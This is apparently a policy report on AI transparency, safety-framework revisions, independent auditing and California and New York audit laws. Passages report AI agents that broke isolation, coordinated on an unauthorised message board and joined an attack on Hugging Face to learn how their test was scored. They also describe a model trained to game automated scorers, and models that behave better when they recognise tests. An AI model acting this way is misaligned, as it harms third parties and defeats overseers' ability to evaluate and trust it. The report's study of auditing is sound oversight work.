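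A company can also avoid a score by refusing to take part. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and have no 2025 score, but the researchers scored Anthropic and xAI anyway because their models were too important to leave out. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

Some of the fall in disclosure is real. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of words), but gave no figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

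The companies gave reasons for withholding some of the information. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary. Google argued that competitors could work out its methods by combining the amount of computing it used with other details, and that attackers might exploit the same information. Companies facing copyright lawsuits also have an incentive not to list the works they copied.

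IBM's results show that a company can publish almost everything and stay in business. It earned all 34 points for data, computing and other inputs. However, IBM put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, so it may have had less to lose from disclosure than the companies that build the largest models. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

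### Little information about use, and less about benefit

What happens after release matters most for judging whether a system is beneficial. On average, companies earned 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact, a category that covers which products contain a model and who uses them. No company published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI earned no points for usage data.

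Companies don't always know how heavily people use their models or for what. IBM and Writer explained that their business customers have this information instead. A company that releases a model's weights has a similar problem, because people can run the model on their own computers without telling anyone, so openness can make usage harder to report. A company that runs its own chatbot has much less excuse for not reporting usage. Anthropic, for example, has published an analysis of a million consumer conversations and studies of the economic tasks people use its models for.

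Only one of the 100 indicators is directly about benefit: "Is an assessment of the benefits of deploying the model disclosed?" It is one of seven indicators on impact. Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI earned no points on any of the seven, so at most nine of the 13 companies can have earned this one.

Even a yes would be weak evidence of benefit, because a company can qualify by publishing an assessment that makes no comparison with what people would have done otherwise. A randomised trial like Google's would be much more informative than a collection of customer testimonials, but both could earn the same single yes-or-no point. That point also doesn't account for people who lose out because somebody else used the model.

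Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers this area in more detail. Its staff reviewed more than 150 documents to see how far 13 organisations had progressed since 2025 in publishing four kinds of information: usage, research on effects on society, incidents and policy violations, and feedback from users. The leading organisations had made significant progress on usage and moderate progress on the rest. The other organisations had made only limited progress on reporting incidents. (For usage, the published summary rates their progress as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another.)

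Partnership on AI's report concludes that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but outsiders can't tell how common other kinds of misuse are. Companies have also warned about risks to entry-level workers, but haven't published research on how the people who label the companies' training data are treated. Partnership on AI depends partly on funding from AI companies, so it has little reason to exaggerate these gaps.

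Better usage figures would still not answer the main question, which is whether AI systems benefit people. If a company reported that two million people a month asked its chatbot about chest pain, doctors and regulators would learn how much depends on the quality of its advice, but not whether anyone got to hospital sooner.

### Safety promises that change without notice

A company can also keep disclosing a document while changing the promises in it. The developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which set out what would make a model too dangerous to train or release and what the company would do about it. A researcher who checks only whether a framework exists will not notice if the company weakens it.

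In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens. He collected every public version he could obtain of 12 developers' frameworks, and any explanations the companies published for their revisions. Seven of the developers had issued at least two versions. He compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and recorded 710 cases in which a company had kept, changed, removed or added a commitment.

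A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, who had to act, what triggered it, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow. For each material change, Zhu asked whether somebody who read only the company's own explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. For eight of the 12 pairs, there was an explanation to read:

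| What the company's explanation revealed | Material changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the general area of the change | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Companies left 30% or 64% of their changes unannounced, depending on how strictly one reads the explanations. These figures exclude xAI, which revised its framework four times, made 88 material changes and explained none of them.

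An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates". DeepMind described its thresholds as "sharpened" when it announced the changes, although outsiders would now find it harder to tell whether a model had crossed this one. OpenAI had committed to continuing to give outside researchers and governments access to its models. In the next version of its framework, OpenAI made this access optional, and its list of 12 changes omitted this one.

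Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated one. If the 173 new commitments are included, that share falls to just under half of all material changes, so the study doesn't show that frameworks are simply shrinking. On the strict reading, companies failed to announce 70% of the changes that loosened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that tightened one.

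The study's main weakness is its coding. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round, although Anthropic's own framework is among the documents. Zhu then corrected the codes using rules he had written, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 cases. They agreed closely with him on which changes were material, but much less closely on which ones the company had announced. On that sample, their codes gave rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% for his, so the exact figures are uncertain by at least a few percentage points. Counting each section of a framework once, instead of each commitment, has a larger effect and lowers the strict rate to 49%.

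None of this proves that companies hid anything. Employees who write a list of changes may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments. Weakening a commitment can also improve it, if the original was unworkable. But an auditor who has only the latest version will mistake every unannounced change for original text.

Publishing a marked-up copy of the text, with every insertion and deletion visible, would solve most of this problem with very little effort. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which contained 86 material changes. Zhu checked one of the marked-up revisions in full. The marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's accompanying explanations omitted two. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to justify material changes to its framework within 30 days, but a company can justify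 a revision in general terms without listing what it changed.

### How disclosure is supposed to work

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 policies that make organisations publish specific facts for a specific purpose, an approach they call targeted transparency. Such a policy works when people learn something that matters to them and choose differently as a result. The organisation then notices and, to win them back, changes its conduct in a way that serves the policy's purpose.

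Suppose companies had to publish how often their medical chatbots tell people with emergencies to stay at home. For this to help a man with asthma, he or somebody acting for him would have to see the figure, understand it and be able to switch to a safer chatbot. The company would have to lose enough users to care. It would then have to improve the advice rather than find some other way to improve the figure.

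The index offers some support for this theory. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 in 2025, compared with about 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two that sell mainly to consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses demand more information because they take on a model's risks when they build it into their own products. Consumers can do much less with a description of training data. But only four companies were business-focused, and one, Amazon, scored 39.

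In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make the more basic criticism that people who call for transparency tend to confuse seeing a system with understanding it, and understanding it with being able to hold anyone responsible. A hospital could download all of a chatbot's weights and still not know why it misjudges asthma. A job applicant might understand exactly why hiring software rejected her but be unable to do anything about it because every employer in her field uses the same product.

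In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three fallacies in laws on training data. Legislators assume that the facts they ask for will serve their purpose, that companies will report those facts truthfully, and that the reports will change what companies do.

A California law, AB 2013, illustrates what is called a specification gap. It requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. A novelist who reads that a model's data "includes copyrighted works" still doesn't know whether it includes her novel. To find out, she would need a service that checks whether a particular text was in the data, which the law doesn't require.

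More information about an AI system doesn't always show whether it is beneficial. Suppose a medical chatbot is meant to work equally well for every group of patients. Even a complete description of its training data would not show whether it does, because developers can correct for unbalanced data during training and can also build a biased model from balanced data. Somebody would have to test the chatbot on patients from each group.

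Laws can require disclosures that no one checks. Shen and colleagues point out that food labels are a poor model for the AI "nutrition labels" that advocates often call for. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later gave up random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data is harder to check than vitamin content, because an outsider with access only to the finished model usually can't establish what data it was trained on.

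A company might also reasonably decide that breaking AB 2013 is cheaper than complying with it. If it admits to using copyrighted books, it may face a large lawsuit from their authors. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, and Shen and colleagues expect the state to rely on the same unfair-competition law that it has used against OpenAI, with penalties of at most $2,500 per violation.

The impact gap occurs when truthful and relevant information fails to change anything. American home buyers can receive 50 different disclosure forms, which makes it hard for them to notice the risks. Someone who objects to models trained on copyrighted text may find that every good model was trained that way. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After a US law required food makers to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring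 too much than too little. People with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from.

Shen and colleagues recommend giving each disclosure requirement one clear purpose, using a standard format, and writing for intermediaries such as journalists and researchers, who can turn technical documents into advice for other people. Writing for intermediaries seems right for medical chatbots. Few patients would read a 100-question report, but a doctors' association could read it and advise them which chatbots to avoid.

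### Restaurant grades and heart surgeons

For years, restaurant hygiene grades were the standard example of disclosure that works. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their latest inspection grade, A, B or C, on a card in the window. The cards met nearly every condition in the theory. Customers could understand a card in a second, saw it just before deciding where to eat, and could usually walk to another restaurant. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, customers had begun to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food-related illness had fallen by about 20%.

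The evidence for the last finding, that the grades kept people out of hospital, is now weak. In 2019 Daniel Ho, who also co-wrote the paper on data transparency, re-examined it with Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, using more years of data and more kinds of records. Southern California had suffered an exceptionally large salmonella outbreak shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading saw a similar drop. The grades may still have made restaurants cleaner, or at least better at passing inspections.

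The episode matters for AI because the original study had better evidence than any study of AI disclosure has so far. It used official inspection scores, hospital records and comparisons with other counties, but a coincidence in timing still produced a convincing but probably mistaken result.

Report cards on heart surgery had a more harmful effect. In the early 1990s, New York and then Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons often know things about a patient that the adjustment misses. A surgeon could therefore improve his published record by turning away the patients most likely to die.

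Death rates after bypass surgery in New York fell, and supporters credited the report cards. In a 2003 paper, David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite compared all elderly heart-attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania, including those who never had an operation, with similar patients elsewhere. They found that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients. Sicker patients fared worse and the cost of care rose, so the report cards did harm overall, at least in the first few years. Later studies have been more mixed, and some hospitals used their report card results to find and fix real problems.

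The published figure covered only the people who had surgery, while much of the harm fell on those who did not. A rule about medical chatbots could go wrong in the same way. If companies had to publish how many emergencies their chatbots missed, the easiest way to improve the figure would be to send almost everyone to hospital. Companies could also program the chatbots to refuse any questions that sounded serious, which would remove the hardest cases from the count and leave the people who asked them without advice. A regulator could discourage both tactics by also requiring companies to publish the number of false alarms and refusals, but would probably have to keep adding measures as companies adapted.

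### What the index has changed

When the Foundation Model Transparency Index first appeared in 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of its creators, said he hoped the scores would motivate companies to "improve their transparency", according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The following year, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The 2024 reports marked which disclosures were new. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), for example, did not mark the size of the training data as new because IBM had already published the figure elsewhere.

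The index very probably caused most of these disclosures, because companies made them in reports they wrote at the researchers' request. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new information accounted for about half of their points. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used, and others explained how they enforced their rules for users. The number of disclosures overstates how much some answers revealed, since multiple companies earned points about the treatment of data workers by clarifying that they did not use any.

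Wan and colleagues report that some companies created internal procedures for preparing their disclosures, which changed how they report but not necessarily how they build or supervise their models. Nobody has shown that a company trained a model on better data, paid its data workers more or delayed an unsafe release because of its score. Such evidence would be hard to get, since companies rarely explain these decisions and there is no comparable group of companies without scores.

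The disclosures have not lasted either. Half as many companies wrote their own reports in 2025 as in 2024. AI21 Labs had disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions of its earlier model, but for its newer model it referred readers to its suppliers' environmental programmes.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little to gain from a high one. They expect the EU's requirement to publish a summary of training data to raise scores from 2026, because they matched their questions to the official template. No similar rule requires companies to publish an assessment of benefits. Large customers could supply some of the missing incentive. For example, a hospital group that refused to buy any chatbot without published results from real patients would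 give companies a financial reason to run the studies and publish them.

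## Independent auditors and evaluators

A hospital group that demanded results from real patients would still have to decide whether to believe the company that supplied those results. Auditors can help because they see systems and records that customers can't. But an audit is useful only if the auditor can see enough to catch a false claim and can report it without serious harm to itself.

### From contract to consequence

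Suppose the maker of a medical chatbot claims that it sends at least 95% of people with emergency symptoms to emergency care. An audit of this claim usually begins with a contract in which the company hires the auditor and the two agree on a fee and what the auditor may publish. They then agree on the scope, which includes the version of the chatbot, the standard it must meet and the situations that count. If the scope is narrow, a pass can mean almost nothing. For example, an audit that covers only textbook emergencies described in English won't show how the chatbot responds when a daughter describes her father's asthma attack in Spanish.

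The auditor next needs access to the chatbot that patients use, with the same hidden instructions. A careful auditor writes new test cases, because the company may have trained the model on published ones. Doctors decide the right advice for each case before they see any replies. The auditor runs every case several times, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

The report should give the results and list what the auditor couldn't check. In response, the company might fix the chatbot, a hospital might cancel its contract, or a regulator might impose a fine.

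An evaluation can be much narrower than an audit. An evaluator might only measure how often a model manages to break into a computer system, while an auditor would also have to judge whether the company took the precautions it had promised for a model that capable.

### What an auditor can see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues compared what auditors can learn from different kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send the model questions and read its answers. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company made and tested the model, such as its training data, code and internal results. Evaluators who work inside the company can also question staff and watch how they make decisions.

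| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send questions and read answers | Failures in the cases tried | Failures nobody thought to look for |
| Weights and internal calculations | Calculate which inputs cause failures; retrain a copy | Abilities and tendencies that ordinary questions don't bring out | What staff knew and did |
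| Training and testing records | Search the data; compare internal results with public claims | Test questions in the training data; known but unpublished problems | Anything the company didn't record or hand over |
| A place inside the company | Interview staff; follow a decision as they make it | Whether staff follow the written procedures | Decisions made elsewhere or after the evaluator leaves |

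An auditor with access to a model's weights can calculate how changing each word of a question would alter the model's reply. Software can use these calculations to find a wording that produces dangerous advice much faster than by trying wordings at random. An auditor can also retrain a copy of the model on a few new examples. If the copy then explains how to build a weapon, the original probably still had that knowledge and had only learned to refuse such requests.

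Companies worry that auditors could leak or lose the weights. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run their programs on the company's computers or work in a secure room on its premises, so they don't need to take a copy away.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) provides some direct evidence that auditors' access matters. In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted automated scoring systems would rate highly, even if users wouldn't want them. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that these systems rated recipes with chocolate more highly. Four teams who didn't know about this objective then investigated the model. The three teams with the weights and training data all discovered it, while the team that could only query the model did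 not. Four teams is a very small sample, and the researchers had planted the objective. The successful teams also all had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which they needed.

Querying has become a less reliable way to evaluate models as they have got better at recognising tests. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. An outside auditor who could only query the model could not have run this check, and might have overestimated how well the model behaves.

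More recent proposals also address the possibility that a company will mislead its auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, sets out levels of assurance that range from short audits of particular systems to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Auditors at the lower levels have to take more of the company's statements on trust, so the paper recommends that every report state which level the audit reached.

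### METR and the attack on Hugging Face

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published an investigation on 26 August 2026 into the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

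These findings depended on OpenAI's records of what the agents had written and done. Querying the finished model would not have produced them. Even with the records, METR could say only what the agents' motives seemed to be, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions.

The investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services, provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. It also relied on a model from the same family as the agents that had carried out the attack. People would have needed a very long time to read so much material unaided, but a model might overlook or excuse behaviour that resembles its own. Neither the free computing nor the choice of model shows that METR got anything wrong, but repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would be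 a sensible check, if someone other than OpenAI paid for it.

The investigation also covered only one incident, the Hugging Face attack, so even a thorough account could not show how many other attacks there had been. OpenAI already knew about the Medicare breach when METR published its findings, but the public didn't.

### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate the people who check AI systems. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the public couldn't expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as Mondaq explains, despite the CBS headline.

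From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone in California from selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. SB 813 creates a voluntary second tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show the agency that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought forward the agency's deadlines for both schemes.

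| | AB 1405: registered auditors | SB 813: verification organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Everyone who sells covered audits | Auditors who want the credential |
| Legal deadline for the state to act | Open the registry by 1 January 2029 | Set up the system by 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline under the order | 1 December 2027 | 1 May 2027, for publishing the criteria |
| Must developers hire one? | No | No |

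Registered auditors can't check their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign to an audit anyone who had significant responsibility for its subject matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, remedies for any faults, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General.

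Before passing AB 1405, legislators loosened its restriction on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit. The official summary of the final law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company next year could therefore still have a reason to be lenient.

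The definition of a covered audit is also narrow, including only assessments of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An investigation like METR's, which examined why a group of agents attacked another company, probably wouldn't count.

The first draft of SB 813 gave developers a much stronger reason to seek certification. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the person suing would have had to prove otherwise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this an "immunity shield" and noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. Business groups and consumer lawyers both opposed that draft. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from a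 model. The final rule seems better, because developers who could buy protection from lawsuits would have had a strong incentive to choose the most lenient certifier.

### New York City's compulsory audits

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools they use to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

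The audit centres on a simple calculation. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is

0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.7.

A ratio of 1 means the tool selected both groups at the same rate. The law requires similar calculations for race and ethnicity, but it sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.7 can publish the number and keep using the tool, although federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

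For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An employer might have no such tool, might have one that it considers exempt, or might be ignoring the law, and in each case an outsider would see only that no audit had been posted. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". An employer whose audit produces a bad ratio also has a strong reason not to publish it, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit.

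A later audit suggests that weak enforcement was part of the problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but most rejected applicants would never have known that they had anything to complain about. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline to make test complaints about hiring tools, it misdirected 75% of the calls.

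Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing their models just for show. But according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. New York City's experience supports him, but it is a poor test of Bauer-Kahan's view because the city's law was weak. It let employers decide whether it applied to them and didn't make them file their audits with the city. A register of the tools in use would have fixed much of this by letting officials compare it with the published audits.

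### What California may require next

In his September order, Newsom also asked the Government Operations Agency to advise him by 16 November on whether California should go further by placing verification organisations inside the largest developers and having them check the safety documents that SB 53 requires. He also asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organisation would test continually, and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report. Four experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

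The resulting report recommends compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state, not the companies, would set the basic standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This would be a large change from SB 53, which GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies power to verify the companies' claims.

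Verification organisations would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or technical skill. They would have to give regulators their findings without redactions, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. State officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey it in the meantime. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days.

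None of this is law. Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue another order so that agencies could start preparing for bills he expected to pass within months, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). One proposal, from Senator Jerry McNerney, would set safety standards and require evaluations. But Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide how quickly the legislature takes up the bills. Becerra has called the report a starting point and promised "independent verification".

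AI companies commonly object that separate rules in each state would be expensive and contradictory. In August 2025, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised concerns about AB 1405, saying that audits are costly and the audit industry is still developing.

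The complaint about fragmented rules is strongest when several governments request the same information in different formats. SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the agency to accept existing audits and reports that meet substantially similar requirements. The complaint is a weaker argument against having any audits. A federal law could replace the separate state requirements, and the Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would make testing compulsory nationally.

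### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies, which included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could hire an auditor, give it very little access and still claim to have complied.

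Two companies had already promised something more demanding. Earlier that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic head Dario Amodei committed his company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working inside a laboratory long-term could question the engineers who train a model and see test results before anyone polished them for publication.

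It is unclear whether the companies have carried out these pledges. They could show that they have by naming the evaluators and publishing the terms of their work, including which models and records the evaluators may see and whether they can publish without permission. Without those terms, outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator has full access or almost none.

### When the client pays the auditor

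An auditor that depends on a company for fees or access has a reason not to upset it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say they must be careful if they want a company to let them back in.

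This pressure can exist even when the company pays no fee. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. A company can have good reason to remove trade secrets, but if it can block the whole report, readers can't know whether it would have approved a harsher one.

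Milad Pira of California State University, Bakersfield, told KERO, a local television station, that independence is "not about who writes the check" but about whether an auditor can tell the truth without consequences. But whoever pays the auditor usually controls those consequences. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI auditing to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted.

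Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. California's November report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to give several evaluation groups full editorial control and the same access as the companies' own safety staff. If one group missed a problem or played it down, another might report it.

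The best evidence for changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit whatever the true level. In a randomised experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

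The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that a central fund alone would be enough. Rechecking may have mattered a great deal, and AI evaluations would be harder to recheck. A second inspector can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, but two competent evaluators can reach different conclusions about a model because they chose different tests. Sharing results, as Siegel-Singh suggests, would help because other evaluators could then judge the quality of the work.

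California's report also proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge could work if audits became compulsory, but while they remain voluntary, it would give companies another reason to skip them.

### What a pass leaves open

Even an honest audit with full access describes a system only at the time of the audit. A company can change a chatbot's hidden instructions overnight or replace the model within months. Pira compares an audit to a medical check-up and suggests repeating it every six months to a year, but a chatbot could go through many versions in that time. Requiring a new check after any significant change would make more sense.

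Testing also leaves some uncertainty about the version the auditor examined. Suppose a medical chatbot handles all 300 emergencies in an audit correctly. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can't confidently rule out a failure rate just under 1%. At that rate, if 100,000 people a year described an emergency to the chatbot, almost 1,000 would get the wrong advice. This calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble what real patients type, which the British chatbot trial gives good reason to doubt.

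A pass also means only that the system met that standard. California's November report covers catastrophic risk but not discrimination, lost jobs or harm to children's mental health. The report argues that a system of qualified auditors would make those harms easier to evaluate later. Until then, a model could pass every proposed check while rejecting qualified job applicants. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have separated minimum standards, for systems that obey the law, from advanced standards, for systems that do substantially better. But a developer could meet even the advanced standards without showing that its product improved anyone's life.

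Complying with Local Law 144, New York's law on hiring audits, doesn't show that a hiring tool is beneficial. An employer that chose applicants by lottery would, on average, have an impact ratio of 1 for every group, which is the best possible result, but the lottery wouldn't help it find people who could do the job. To learn whether a hiring tool is beneficial, an auditor would need to know who would have got the jobs without it and how those people would have performed. Even a perfect audit under the law couldn't establish this, because the law doesn't require employers to collect that information.

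## Regulators and legal duties that require evidence of benefit

Most AI rules, like New York City's law on hiring tools, aim to prevent harm. A few laws also require someone to show that a product is beneficial, or at least to write down the benefits they expect. These laws cover medical devices, governments' own use of AI, and companies that choose a particular legal form. The table compares them with an EU rule that deals only with harm.

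| Where the rule applies | What somebody has to show | Who judges | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device similar to an older one | It is as safe and effective as the older one | Federal regulator | The company can't sell it by this route |
| US medical device of a new kind | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | Federal regulator | The company can't sell it |
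| Treatment or test for England's health service | It is good value compared with current care | NICE, a public body | NICE doesn't recommend it for routine use |
| AI behind important decisions by US federal agencies | Its expected benefit compared with the existing process | The agency itself | The agency must stop using it or waive the rule |
| High-risk AI in EU public services | Whom it might harm, and the plan for dealing with that | The body using it | National law sets the penalty |
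| Delaware public benefit corporation | Directors balance profit with a stated public benefit | The board, or a court if large stockholders sue | A court could order a remedy |

### Proving that a medical device works

A company can sell a new kind of medical device in the United States only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Under the agency's regulations, an effective device gives "clinically significant results" to a significant portion of the people it is meant for. FDA staff weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. They can accept evidence ranging from controlled trials to well-documented case histories. High-risk devices need premarket approval, while new lower-risk devices can use a route called De Novo.

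This is a real test of benefit, although a device can pass without being better than what doctors already use. But very few AI devices go through it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023. Three went through premarket approval and 20 through De Novo. The other 668, nearly 97%, used the 510(k) route.

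On this route, the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an older device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the company must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions about safety or effectiveness.

Suppose a program already on the market finds 90% of strokes on brain scans. A rival company's program finds 89% of the strokes on 300 stored scans and gets clearance with the older program as its predicate. Neither figure shows whether patients get treatment sooner or recover better, and perhaps nobody tested that for the older program either. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in evidence can spread this way through chains of predicates. Small losses in accuracy could also add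 up. If each of the next five programs found two fewer strokes per hundred than its predicate, the last would find only 80%, though FDA reviewers might well object before then.

The public record contains little evidence from patients. Of the 691 devices, 368 had a public summary that described some part of a study. For 53 devices, researchers had collected at least some of the data prospectively, that is, after planning the study. Six devices had a randomised trial. Only 31 summaries described the participants' demographics. In the later count, only three of 1,357 devices (about 0.2%) had been tested on patient outcomes.

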